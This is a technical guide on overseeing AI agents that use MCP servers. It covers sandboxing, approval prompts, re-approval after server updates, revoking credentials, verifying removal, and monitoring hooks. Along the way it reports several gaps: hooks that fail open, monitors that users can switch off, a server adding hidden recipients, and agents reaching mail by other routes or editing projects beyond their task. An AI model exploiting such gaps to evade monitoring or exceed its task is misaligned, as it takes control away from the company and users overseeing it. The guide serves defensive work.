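A sandbox can keep the mail server out of the employee's documents even if she approves every request without reading it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The mail server needs the network. A sandbox could let the server connect only to the mail provider's address, but the provider would still deliver an email containing a leaked price list.

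In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That makes sense for harm that a sandbox prevents, but not for harm that can occur through a channel the sandbox permits. A sandbox also doesn't keep the agent to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

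Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can stop some leaks that a sandbox would let through. It records which files and data went into each new file, so it can trace `report.csv` back to the raw rows and block the message without anyone's approval. In their tests it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor works only if it has access to every step and the user has stated the restriction clearly.

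In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, just over half of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Checking afterwards can work well for a document with a saved earlier version. It also depends on a record of what the agent did, and the employee may be able to switch off the software that keeps that record.

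An email can't be undone by restoring an earlier version, but its delivery can be delayed. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A mail server could similarly hold each outgoing message for ten minutes, so that the employee can review several together and stop any of them. That would help only if she looks, but she could do it between other tasks rather than during them.

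Data from Claude Code suggest that as people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and intervene more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked users who signed up after 19 September 2025. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, full automatic approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

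This could mean that experienced users have learned when to watch the agent closely. But interruptions would rise even if users were no more watchful, because someone who has turned prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while someone who sees a prompt can refuse. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. To stop an email, the employee has to interrupt the agent before it sends the message, which may leave only a second or two.

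### Testing approval at work

A company can test how well approval works for its own staff by using the same kind of planted request. If its own developers wrote the mail server, they can make it occasionally show employees a request to approve a fictional message, such as one sending a made-up salary list to an outside address. Nothing is sent if the employee approves. The company should tell employees that it runs such tests, as many companies already do with phishing tests, and should review the results by team, not by individual.

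The test has to include harmless messages too, because an employee who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also place some of the fictional messages late in a long run of prompts, where refusals fell to about 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

Small tests can mislead. If employees refuse 5 of 20 harmful messages, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. With 25 refusals out of 100, the range narrows to about 17% to 35%. Even 35% would be too low for a company that relies on approval to keep its price list private. That company would do better to block attachments to outside addresses than to ask employees to approve them.

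## Keeping an approval tied to the software that was approved

Even a careful approval can go out of date. Suppose the employee chose "always allow" for `read_messages` in March, after checking that the mail server came from a developer she trusted and offered only two tools. By September the server may be a newer program with more tools, and the client may apply her company's policy differently. An approval for one call leaves little time for such changes, but a standing approval can end up covering software she never considered.

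Whether an approval still applies after the software changes depends on what the client recorded when the user gave it. If the client stored only the names of the server and the tool, the approval covers whatever later appears under those names.

### When the program changes

The most common change is an update. Directory extensions update automatically by default, and some local servers can change without the client installing anything. An example in Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* starts a server with the command `npx -y airtable-mcp-server`. `npx` runs packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, and downloads them if necessary. Because the command doesn't specify a version, it can run different code at different times, but an allowlist entry for the exact command still matches every time.

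Exact matching is more useful when the command includes a version. If the company approves a command that ends in `mail-server@1.4.2`, the employee can't change it to `mail-server@1.5.0` until an administrator edits the list.

Most updates are legitimate, but an attacker can also publish one. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) cites attacks on older package collections in which someone took over a maintainer's account and published a malicious release. A client that installs updates automatically would install such a release like any other.

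### When the tool list changes

A new version of the mail server might add `delete_message` or rewrite the description of `read_messages`, which the model relies on when it decides how to use the tool. MCP has a notice for changes to the tool list. In the July 2026 specification, it works like this:

1. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request for notices about tools.
2. The server replies with the kinds of notice it agrees to send.
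3. When the list of tools changes, the server should send `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
4. The client can then request the list again.

Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) prohibits a server from sending notices that the client has not requested, so a client that does not subscribe gets none. The previous version of the protocol did not require a request for this notice. With a local server, the client also has to subscribe again whenever the connection restarts.

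The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed or describe the change. Tool definitions have no version number, so to find out what changed, the client has to keep the old list and compare it with the new one. The rules for the notice let the client decide whether to make that comparison, inform the user or suspend an earlier grant.

Clients handle the notice differently. In *Notifications*, an example from Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript toolkit, the client fetches the list again when the notice arrives. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, explains that the code editor Zed also reloads its tools automatically. But in *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the coding agent's command-line version ignored the notice until they restarted the session.

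Reloading immediately is convenient, but it can give the model access to `delete_message` before the employee knows the tool exists. Ignoring the notice delays access to the new tool, but the model may then rely on an outdated description of the server.

A malicious server can withhold the notice. Even when the server sends it, the notice covers only changes to the list, not to the code behind it. If an update makes `send_message` add a hidden recipient but leaves its name, description and arguments alone, the list stays the same. A client should therefore compare the lists every time it fetches one, and should not treat an unchanged list as proof that the server behaves as before.

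Saved lists complicate the comparison. Under the current protocol, a server suggests how long clients may reuse its list, and Model Context Protocol gives an example of five minutes. Claude Code also has an optional cache for remote servers. With the cache on, a session can start with a list from an earlier session and connect to the server only when the model first calls a tool. The client would then need to check for changes after connecting and before letting that first call run.

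A remote server's tools can change without new software, because the server may offer different tools depending on the caller's credential. If the company ran the mail server remotely, `delete_message` could appear when the employee replaced a read-only token with one for full access.

### When another program has the same name

The employee might replace her mail server with a different one that is also named "mail", or open a project whose configuration file defines its own "mail" server. Claude Code shows a warning in its server list if the same name has different endpoints in more than one place. A newly downloaded project also cannot approve its own servers before the user trusts the folder.

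Claude Code reserves the names of its built-in servers. Before version 2.1.205, according to Anthropic, it did not reserve "Claude Browser", one of the names of the built-in server for the desktop app's preview pane, so a user's server could register under that name.

These cases help explain Anthropic's warning that a server-name entry "is not a security control". If a company's allowlist has a command entry for at least one local server, Claude Code no longer accepts name matches for any local server. Adding the first command entry therefore prevents other local programs from being accepted just because they use an approved name, but it also blocks local servers that the company had approved only by name.

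Codex requires a server's name and identity to both match an approved entry. The identity is the start command for a local server and the web address for a remote one. A different program named "mail" fails the identity check, and the approved program fails the name check if the employee gives it another name. OpenAI's example of a local identity is only a program name, `codex-mcp`, with no folder or version, so an entry like it may still match after someone replaces the file.

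The next table compares these checks with signatures and content hashes. A signature lets the client verify who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. A content hash is a short value computed from a file or text, and almost any change to that file or text produces a different value.

| Check | What must match | What can change unnoticed | Harmless change that breaks the match |
|---|---|---|---|
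| Label | The name someone typed | The whole program | Renaming the server |
| Exact command | The program and every argument | The files that the command runs | Adding a harmless option |
| Web address | The approved host or path | Everything the operator runs there | Moving to a new host |
| Signature | The publisher's signing key | Any new version signed with that key | Replacing the key |
| Hash of the program | Every byte of the files covered | Anything the program downloads later | Every update, including security fixes |
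| Hash of the tool list | Names, descriptions and arguments | The code behind the tools | Correcting a typing error |

A signature and a hash are useful together for the local mail server because the signature confirms that an update came from the same developer, and the hash shows that it isn't the version the company approved. The company can then decide whether to approve the new version.

Strict matching helps an allowlist but weakens a denylist. If the company denies the command `npx -y unapproved-package`, someone can add one argument and the altered command no longer matches. The company can avoid this problem by allowing only approved commands, which blocks the altered command too.

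### When the client reads a policy differently

The effect of a grant or a block can also change while the server and the policy stay the same. Two cases from 2026, neither involving an attack, come from one release, Claude Code version 2.1.259.

The first is the change that let most servers in a company's fixed set skip the allowlist. If the set included the mail server but the finance department's allowlist left it out, the server would start loading on that department's laptops after the update, with no prompt or notice.

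As an exception, Claude Code continued to check servers against the allowlist if their configuration takes values from the user's environment, because the company's file alone does not determine what those servers run. For other servers, Anthropic offered administrators the option of giving each group its own fixed set before users upgraded, instead of adding denylist entries.

In the second case, by contrast, an update added restrictions. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) reports that 2.1.259 extended rules against reading certain files to more kinds of shell command, including some that pass a file name as an option. As a result, a rule protecting folders called "build" also blocked `npm run build`, a common command for preparing software. Version 2.1.260 reversed the change the next day, which unblocked the command but also removed the wider protection.

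A programmer whose build command fails will complain immediately, but an employee who gains a mail server may not notice anything wrong. After every client update, a company should therefore test a few things that its policy is supposed to block.

### How often servers change

Kraishan examined the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes may only be rewordings of the description. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

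*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and 3.3% changed their description. About three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Kraishan's and Bharti's results are closer than they seem, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed were 21% of all 21,643 in the registry, and Bharti found that about 19% changed over 89 days.

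Kraishan also found that, among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concluded that a review at installation would typically be out of date the same day. That conclusion holds only for someone who installs a server on the day it first appears. The finding doesn't show that a server the employee installs six months later will change the same day.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so neither study could measure changes to them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) compared versions of 515 servers and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. At that average, about one of the mail server's two tools would eventually change or disappear. But the servers had about 18 versions each, so they may be more active than most, and the figures don't give a monthly rate.

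In a smaller test, *ProbeID* (2026) found that the output of four of 59 tools had changed after 24 hours by more than its normal variation. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change from day to day. A check on behaviour therefore has to distinguish changes in a tool's data from changes in its code.

These rates suggest that the client could ask for approval again after changes without prompting the employee often. If the employee had ten typical registry servers, on average about 1.2 would change in some way within a month, and one would change its description about every three months. Tool definitions may change more often, but the client could still limit prompts to changes that affect what the agent can do.

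### Pinning a version or accepting updates

Pinning means staying on one version until someone decides to change it. It stops a malicious or careless release from reaching the laptop automatically, but it also stops security fixes. If version 1.4.2 has a flaw that attackers can exploit through an email, staying on it becomes more dangerous once the developer publishes a fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

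A version number may not fix all the code that a server runs. *ProbeID* reports that reinstalling four servers at their recorded versions changed the behaviour of three tools, possibly because packages often load other packages whose versions the number does not fix. To keep the mail server the same, the company would have to store the package with everything it depends on and check a hash of the whole.

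Little direct evidence shows whether pinning or updating MCP servers is safer. In Kraishan's data, recently maintained servers did not have fewer serious security findings than others after adjustment for size, age and popularity. But this comparison is between different servers, not old and new versions of the same one, so it is weak evidence against installing a known fix.

A short delay is a reasonable compromise. The IT department could test routine updates for a week before releasing them, and release security fixes the same day after a brief check. It should still check every update labeled a security fix, because an attacker could use that label too.

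The client needs similar treatment. As of 10 November 2026, Claude Desktop updated itself by default and forced a restart within 72 hours of preparing an update. According to Anthropic, a plan's owner could turn off automatic updates, but users could still update from the app's menu, and an update already on the machine would still install.

A company can set a minimum and a maximum version for Claude Code, and a client outside that range exits at startup (Anthropic, 2026). If the company had set the maximum to 2.1.258, it could have added its denylist entries before anyone ran 2.1.259. It would then have to raise the maximum promptly, or its employees would miss later fixes.

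### A re-approval rule for the mail server

Suppose the developer releases version 1.5.0 of the mail server. It fixes a flaw in the login code, rewords the description of `read_messages`, lets `send_message` add blind-copy recipients and introduces `delete_message`. If the employee had to approve the update as a whole, she would have to accept the new powers to get the fix. The company can avoid this by treating each change separately.

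| Change | Who reviews it | Effect on existing grants |
|---|---|---|
| Code only, same publisher and tool list | IT department | They continue after a test |
| Reworded description | IT department | They continue if the meaning is the same |
| New argument for an existing tool | IT department and employee | The grant for that tool ends |
| New tool | IT department and employee | The new tool starts without a grant |
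| New publisher, or new host for a remote server | IT department and employee | All grants end, as for a new server |

The IT department first runs version 1.5.0 with a test mailbox. It asks the agent to send one message, checks the provider's record for unexpected recipients and looks at which network addresses the server contacted. This can reveal harmful code that a comparison of tool lists would miss, but it won't catch a server that becomes harmful only after the test.

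The employee needs to know that the agent could now send blind copies and delete messages, so that she can decide about each. She doesn't need to review the login code. She already approves every outgoing message, so for blind copies the client only has to show her the new recipient field. If she has no use for `delete_message`, the company can leave it blocked and still install the fix.

MCP's change notice doesn't enforce this rule, so a company may have to apply much of it by hand. Claude Code has a narrower safeguard for one kind of file. Since 9 November 2026, users have been able to give its remote-control command a settings file that applies to every session it starts. According to Anthropic (2026), if the file changes, no new session starts until the user restarts the command. The user can restart without reading the change, but the new settings don't take effect unnoticed.

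A similar pause for the mail server should cover only the tools that changed. If the IT department finds that the new description of `read_messages` means the same as the old one, the employee's scheduled task can still read the suppliers' messages at six on Monday morning and leave drafts for her. The new blind-copy option and `delete_message` can stay paused until she arrives.

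## Disabling or uninstalling the software and checking that access has ended

Suppose the employee hands responsibility for the supplier mail to a colleague and no longer wants the agent in her mailbox. Clicking "Uninstall" removes the program, but the mail provider may still accept its token, and the client may still store her "always allow" setting for `read_messages`. Complete removal takes seven steps.

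| Step | For the mail server | What can remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop running sessions | Close every session and scheduled run that uses it | The server, which loads again in the next session |
| 2. Disable the tool | Turn the server off in each client and project | The program, the credential and the grants |
| 3. Revoke the credential | Cancel the token, or change the password, at the mail provider | Access tokens that the provider has already issued |
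| 4. Withdraw operating-system permissions | Take back folder access from the agent or the client | Copies of files that the agent has already read |
| 5. Uninstall | Delete the program | Settings, grants, backups and session records |
| 6. Delete configuration and saved grants | Remove the server's entry and any rules that name its tools | Other routes to the mailbox |
| 7. Test | Try to reach the mailbox by every known route | Routes that nobody thought of |

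Revoking access comes before uninstalling the software because a program normally cancels a token by sending it back to the provider. If the employee uninstalls first, her laptop may no longer have the token even though the provider still accepts any copy of it. She then has to cancel the permission in her account settings at the provider.

If someone may have stolen the credential, the user should revoke it before doing anything else, because closing her own sessions does not stop a thief from using a copy on another computer.

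### Ending sessions that are still running

Closing the session is usually enough to stop a local server. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code signals the server process to stop and forces it to stop if it is still running half a second later. On Windows, it also ends any processes the server started. Anthropic doesn't mention those processes for macOS and Linux, so on a Mac the employee should check that the mail server hasn't left a helper program running.

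A remote server can continue working after the employee closes Claude Code. Since version 2.1.304, a server can accept a long job as a "task", a feature still in public beta, and run it on its own machine. If the company ran the mail server remotely and the agent had asked it to send 200 delivery reminders, the server would keep sending them. She should stop the task while the server is still connected, because a request to cancel can't reach a disconnected server. Even then, the server may finish the job, according to Anthropic.

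When an administrator deletes a company-provided server, interactive sessions disconnect from it, but non-interactive runs stay connected. If the employee's Monday task starts as a non-interactive run at 6:00 and the administrator deletes the server's entry at 6:05, the agent can keep reading mail until the task finishes. To stop it sooner, someone has to end the run or revoke the credential.

An administrator who turns off MCP with an empty fixed set of servers should also ask users to restart their sessions, because Anthropic says that servers a user has added stop loading when that user next starts a session.

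Taking a remote server offline doesn't disable it in the client. After a connection drops, an interactive Claude Code session can keep retrying for up to about a day, and it may reconnect automatically if the server returns in that time. Disabling the server in the client stops the retries.

A newly blocked server disappears from the user's list without explanation, so an employee who no longer sees the mail server there can't tell whether someone removed it or only blocked it. She has to look in the configuration file to find out. A blocked server can load again when the administrator lifts the block.

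Old sessions need checking as well, because reopening one can restore a permission, as it did with folder access in Claude Cowork.

### Finding every copy of the server

Switching off a server in Claude Code affects only the current project. If the employee disables the mail server while working in her suppliers folder, it can still load when she starts Claude Code in another folder.

She may also have defined the server more than once. Claude Code can read a server's definition from her private settings for the current project, a file shared with the project, her user-wide settings, a plugin or her claude.ai account. When several of these define the same server, it uses the first in that order. If she deletes the private definition, Claude Code uses the next one, so the tools may look unchanged. The removal command prints which configuration it changed, such as "local config", which confirms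 only that the definition was removed from there.

Connectors, the servers she has added to her claude.ai account, can cause the same surprise. Claude Code hides a connector while she has her own entry for the same address. Once she deletes that entry, the connector can appear automatically.

Each client also keeps its own configuration. On a Mac, Claude Code can import servers from Claude Desktop, which creates a second entry for each one. Removing the original entry doesn't remove the imported one.

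Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, provides a command that removes its MCP server from Claude Desktop. According to Anaconda, the change takes effect only after a restart, and the command makes a dated backup of the old configuration file unless the user opts out. If that file contained a password, the backup contains it too.

### Revoking the credential

If the mail server uses OAuth, it holds an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token to the mail provider with each request, and this token expires quickly, often after an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the server get new access tokens without asking the employee to sign in again.

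*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to cancel its tokens and gives uninstalling as one reason to do so. The program sends the token to the provider's revocation address. The provider checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates it and possibly other tokens from the same sign-in.

The standard requires providers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens, because some access tokens are self-contained. These carry everything the mail service needs to accept a request, so the service doesn't have to check with the sign-in system and may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Other access tokens are only references that the service looks up each time, so revoking them can take effect immediately.

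The provider's reply is weak evidence that revocation worked. Under the standard, the provider returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid. A faulty mail server that sent only half the token would therefore receive a success code, and the real token would keep working.

Claude Code doesn't revoke a remote server's tokens when the user removes the server. It deletes its own copies, but the provider still accepts any other copies. Anthropic advises first running `claude mcp logout`, which revokes the tokens if the provider supports it, and then `claude mcp remove`.

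That command covers only the tokens Claude Code holds for remote servers. The employee's local mail server signs in to her mailbox with its own credential, so she should revoke it with the mail provider. For Google accounts, Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* directs users to Security Checkup and administrators to the Admin console.

If the company runs an MCP server for its staff, it can shut the server down or revoke the tokens, and the effects differ. JFrog, which makes a platform for storing and distributing software, describes both in JFrog's *Disable MCP Server*:

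| Action | What the agent gets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the MCP service | Error 404, "not found" | The tokens |
| Revoke everyone's tokens | Error 401, "unauthorised" | The running service |
| Delete the server from one user's client | No connection from that client | The user's token |
| Revoke one user's tokens | Error 401 for that user | The user's ability to authorise again |

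If a company only shuts the service down, unexpired tokens may work again when someone restarts it. Revoking the tokens prevents this, but users can then sign in again. JFrog provides no way to block one person from this integration alone, so an administrator who wants to keep an employee's agent out permanently has to disable the employee's account on the whole platform.

### How long a copied credential keeps working

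Suppose someone copied both of the mail server's tokens before the employee removed it, and her company's mail is on Microsoft 365. By default, a Microsoft access token lasts one hour, and a refresh token for an ordinary desktop program lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours. After she uninstalls the server:

time the copy works = time until someone revokes the refresh token + remaining life of the last access token

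If she revokes the refresh token as she uninstalls, access lasts at most one more hour. If she only uninstalls, a copy of the token that nobody has used yet remains usable for 90 days. If she uninstalls at 17:00 on Friday and the IT department revokes the token at 9:00 on Monday, the copy can provide access for 64 + 1 = 65 hours.

Access can also last longer than 90 days. Each time a program uses a refresh token, it gets a new one, and Microsoft does not revoke the old one. Someone who uses the copy every week can therefore keep renewing it. *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) describes the 90 days as a limit on inactivity and gives the maximum age as "until-revoked". In *Question about refresh tokens*, Mathur (2022) confirmed to a customer on Microsoft's behalf that a token in daily use should not expire.

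| What happens | How long a copied credential can work |
|---|---|
| Uninstall only, and nobody uses the copy | 90 days |
| Uninstall only, and someone keeps using the copy | Until someone revokes it |
| Uninstall and revoke the refresh token | Up to 1 hour |
| The same, with 8-hour access tokens | Up to 8 hours |
| The server stored a password, and she only uninstalls | Until the password changes |

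Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK's Ministry of Justice keeps access tokens at one hour. It refuses requests for longer ones because it could not cut off a stolen eight-hour token before the token expired.

Microsoft can sometimes end access sooner than the table suggests. Under continuous access evaluation, its sign-in service notifies Exchange Online, its mail service, of certain events, such as an administrator revoking all of a user's refresh tokens. Exchange then rejects that user's existing access tokens, usually within minutes, though Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

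The drawback is that programs that support this system get access tokens lasting up to 28 hours. Microsoft's list of events that trigger the cut-off doesn't include withdrawing permission from a single app. If the IT department withdraws only the mail server's permission, a long token might therefore keep working into the next day. Revoking all the employee's tokens is safer, though she will have to sign in again everywhere else.

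Changing her password may not help. At Microsoft, it revokes the tokens if she signed in with that password, but not if she signed in another way, such as with a security key. It also does not revoke the tokens of "confidential clients", which are typically programs that run on a company's servers. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a Google password revokes the tokens of apps that can read the user's mail.

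Google's limit for unused tokens also differed from Microsoft's. The forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period* quotes Google's documentation as setting the limit at six months, compared with Microsoft's 90 days.

A proposed standard, IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), would let a company ask a service to cancel all of one user's tokens with a single request. The draft requires the service to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that it invalidate access tokens, so access tokens could keep working for up to an hour.

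### Withdrawing operating-system permissions

The employee's mail server runs under her own Windows account, so it has no separate file permission that she can remove. If she gave folder access to the client as a whole, its other servers may also depend on that access, and she can withdraw it only if none of them needs it.

If an agent has its own account in the Windows preview, she can set its file access to "Never allow". Microsoft says the agent's access also appears in the folders' access control settings, so the IT department can check there too.

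In December 2025, Microsoft listed a known issue in which profiles that Intune managed for agent accounts could remain on a computer after the user closed the Copilot Actions conversation or the app. The issue affected company computers that use Endpoint Privilege Management, a tool for controlling administrator rights. The leftover profiles were normally in `C:\Users`, and their names typically ended in `_$`. Microsoft was working on a fix.

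A leftover profile doesn't prove that an agent still has access, and Microsoft's note doesn't explain what the profile allows. The IT department should check whether the agent's account still exists and which folders it can open. A company that counts agent accounts from user folders could also mistake old profiles for active agents.

### Uninstalling and deleting what is left

Senkani, a tool that adds an MCP server and hooks to Claude Code, has an uninstaller that removes the server entry, the hooks, any scheduled jobs and the folders Senkani created in projects. The uninstaller can print a list of these items before deleting anything. But according to Senkani's *Clean uninstall*, a separate command, `senkani wipe`, deletes an authentication token and doesn't uninstall the program. A user who runs only one of the two commands may leave part of the tool behind.

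Removing the whole client can also be incomplete. Uninstalling Claude Code leaves its settings folder, `~/.claude`, in place, according to All Things How, a site of technical guides. MacPaw, which makes Mac utilities, adds that the desktop app or an editor extension will recreate the folder the next time it runs. A clean removal therefore requires uninstalling those before deleting the folder.

Saved permissions can remain after the software they were for is removed. Claude Code's permission rules identify a tool by a name that combines the server's name and the tool's, such as `mcp__mail__read_messages`. Anthropic says that removing a remote server also deletes its stored tokens and client registration, but doesn't mention permission rules, so the employee should search her settings for rules that contain the server's name. If she leaves one and later installs another server called "mail",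 the old rule could apply to it.

For servers that come with a project, `claude mcp reset-project-choices` clears her earlier approvals, so that Claude Code asks again.

Anthropic advises against deleting the settings files outright because they also hold account details and preferences. Deleting them can also remove blocks she has set herself. For example, Claude Code records which servers she has switched off in each project in `~/.claude.json`, and `claude purge` deletes a project's entry in that file along with its other stored data. If the mail server is still in her user-wide settings, purging the project could turn it back on there.

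Claude Code's session records are easy to forget. They are unencrypted files containing everything that passes through a tool, which can include the text of her messages and any password that a command printed. Claude Code deletes most of these records after 30 days by default, but keeps those from Claude Desktop and Cowork sessions indefinitely unless someone sets a limit.

`claude purge` removes a project's records sooner, but leaves some temporary files and any memory snapshots a user has made for troubleshooting. A snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held at the time. Revoking a credential makes the saved copy useless, but the conversation can still be read. If the company removes the server after an incident, it should copy the records somewhere safe before deleting them, because they may be the best evidence of what the agent did.

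### Other routes to the same mailbox

Even after the first six steps, the agent may still be able to send mail through a browser where the employee is signed in to her webmail.

Agents can switch to a different tool without anyone telling them to. In a guide to connecting a first server, Anthropic advises users to name the server in their request, because Claude might otherwise answer the question with another tool, such as one that fetches web pages.

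The browser needs to be handled separately because it uses session cookies instead of the mail server's tokens. At Microsoft, signing out everywhere ends the browser's cookies but leaves refresh tokens valid. Revoking her tokens also ends Microsoft's own cookies, but a website she signed in to with her Microsoft account may have started its own session. Microsoft can't directly cancel that session, so it can last until the website ends it.

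Signing out is only a temporary fix, since the employee will sign in again to read her mail. A more lasting solution is to block the agent's browser tools from opening the webmail address, or to give the agent a browser profile in which she never signs in. In Claude Code, removing the mail server from the company's allowlist doesn't affect the built-in browser tool, Claude in Chrome, which that list doesn't cover. To block Claude in Chrome, an administrator has to put it on the denylist.

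Access through the command line is harder to end. Revoking the credential stops the agent from using a copy left in a backup or session record, but the agent might still be able to use the mail program already on the laptop, which has its own credential.

Removing the capability completely could mean taking away both the browser and the command line, but a coding agent would be of little use without a command line. If the company keeps them, it should record that the agent can still reach the mailbox. Otherwise someone may later rely on the removal, even though it closed only one route.

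### Acceptance tests

The best test is to ask the agent for the result without naming a tool. After the removal, a colleague sends the employee a message containing an invented phrase, and the employee asks the agent to find it. The message has to be new because the agent might find an older one in a saved session.

One failure to find the phrase is weak evidence that access has ended, because an agent that doesn't use the browser on one attempt may use it on the next. She should also tell the agent explicitly to try the browser and the command line.

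| Test | Result if access has ended | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the phrase in a new session | The agent can't find it | Another route to the mailbox |
| Reopen an old session and ask again | The same | A permission or connection tied to that session |
| Ask in another project and in every other client | The same | A second copy of the server's entry |
| Restart the laptop and look for the server's process | No such process | A scheduled job or another program that starts it |
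| Try the old refresh token | The provider refuses it | Revocation didn't work |
| Try the old access token after its normal lifetime | The provider refuses it | Tokens last longer than the company assumed |
| Check the provider's sign-in record a week later | No new sign-ins by the mail server | Someone is using a copy elsewhere |

The two token tests require someone to keep a copy of a credential, which is a risk, so the IT department should run them with a test mailbox. The type of error also matters. If the company runs the mail server remotely, a 404 shows that the service is off but not whether the token is still valid.

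The last test is to reinstall the server. Software often restores its old state when it returns. With the code editor VS Code, for example, Mole, a Mac clean-up tool, explains that deleting only the application leaves settings and extensions in place, and a new installation picks them up again. For the mail server, the IT department can install the same version under the same name on the employee's laptop and watch for three things:

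- If the server signs in to the mailbox without asking for a credential, a stored credential has survived.
- If `read_messages` runs without a prompt, an old grant may have survived.
- If the agent can open her folders without asking, an operating-system permission may have survived.

The department should run this test in an interactive session with manual approval. In auto mode, a prompt may be missing only because the reviewing model allowed the call. Non-interactive runs load a project's servers without a prompt, which can also be mistaken for an old approval still in effect.

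If any of the three things happens, the department should find and delete whatever survived, uninstall the server and repeat the test. It should use a test account for any new sign-in, because signing in to the employee's mailbox would create a new token that someone would have to revoke.

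## Keeping oversight in place when users can switch it off

While the employee's agent was still answering the suppliers, her company might have wanted a record of every message it sent. The IT department could have asked staff to install a small program that logged each tool call. But an employee can uninstall the logger as easily as the mail server, and the mail server works just as well without it.

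Oversight means people's ability to see what an agent does and to approve, correct or stop it. If the software for this runs on the employee's laptop, oversight may depend on her to do four things:

- install the monitor
- leave it on
- read what it records
- stop the agent when something goes wrong

Approving individual calls depends on her too, and she is likely to become less careful as the prompts pile up.

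A company can take over much of this. Device management can install the monitor, and an administrator may be able to lock it. Reading the output is harder, because 200 people's tool calls are more than a small security team can get through. OpenAI (2026) uses a separate AI agent to help with this for its own staff. When security software on a computer raises an alert about Codex, the agent examines the Codex logs, including the original request, the approvals and the tool results, and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI doesn't report how many real problems this has found or missed.

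### Three ways to tie a monitor to a capability

What happens when the employee removes the monitor depends on how the company has connected it to the mail tools.

| Design | Example | If the monitor goes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and monitor go together | The mail server itself sends the company a record of each call | The mail tools go too | The record covers only this server |
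| The capability survives | A separate program logs the calls | The agent carries on unrecorded | Nobody may notice the gap |
| The capability stops | The mail server refuses a call unless the log has accepted it | The mail tools stop until someone restores the log | A fault in the log interrupts work |

Building the log into the mail server is simple, and it prevents the employee from keeping the tools without the record. But if she uninstalls the server and the agent switches to her webmail, the agent can still use her email and the company no longer gets a record of it. The server should also send its records to another machine, because an uninstaller may delete those on the laptop.

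Packaging a monitor with an agent's tools doesn't guarantee that the monitor will be running whenever the tools are. A Codex plugin can include both tools and hooks, which are programs that the client runs at set points in a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, Codex skipped a plugin's hooks until the user had reviewed them, even if the plugin was already installed and enabled. A plugin's tools might therefore be working before its monitor was.

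For the employee's mail, a mixture makes sense. The company could let `read_messages` work without the log but make `send_message` stop when the log is missing. If the log failed, the agent could still prepare drafts but not send them. This is safe only if the agent has no other way to send data out.

### Hooks in Claude Code and Codex

Both clients can run a hook before and after a tool call. If the agent calls `send_message` in Claude Code, this happens:

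1. Before running the tool, Claude Code starts the hook and gives it the tool's name and arguments, including the recipient and the text.
2. The hook can record the call or refuse it. If it returns no decision, Claude Code continues with its usual permission check.
3. After the call, another hook can record the result, but it can't bring the message back.

According to Anthropic, if a hook crashes, can't start or takes too long, Claude Code still carries out the action on most events. A hook that ends with exit code 2 blocks the call, but one that ends with 1, the usual code for an error, normally lets it through. If an administrator mistypes the path to the monitoring program, the hook never runs and the action usually goes ahead unmonitored. The error notice appears in the employee's session, where the administrator won't see it.

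Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can set a hook's `onFailure` option to "block", so that a failed hook stops the agent's action. The option works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address, but not for commands that run in the background. A hook can also call a tool on an MCP server, and if that server isn't connected, the agent's action goes ahead. A company should therefore not build its monitor on a local server that employees can switch off.

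The hook must also match the right tools. The pattern `mcp__mail` matches nothing, while `mcp__mail__.*` matches every tool on the employee's mail server. If the same server comes in a plugin, its tool names include the plugin's name, so the second pattern misses them too. Matching all MCP tools and shell commands is safer than listing servers one by one.

As of May 2026, Codex had a different safeguard. It stored a hash of each ordinary hook that the user had trusted, and skipped any that changed until the user reviewed them again. This protects users from malicious changes. But if a company asked staff to install a logging hook themselves and later changed it, the company would lose records from each employee until that employee reviewed the new version.

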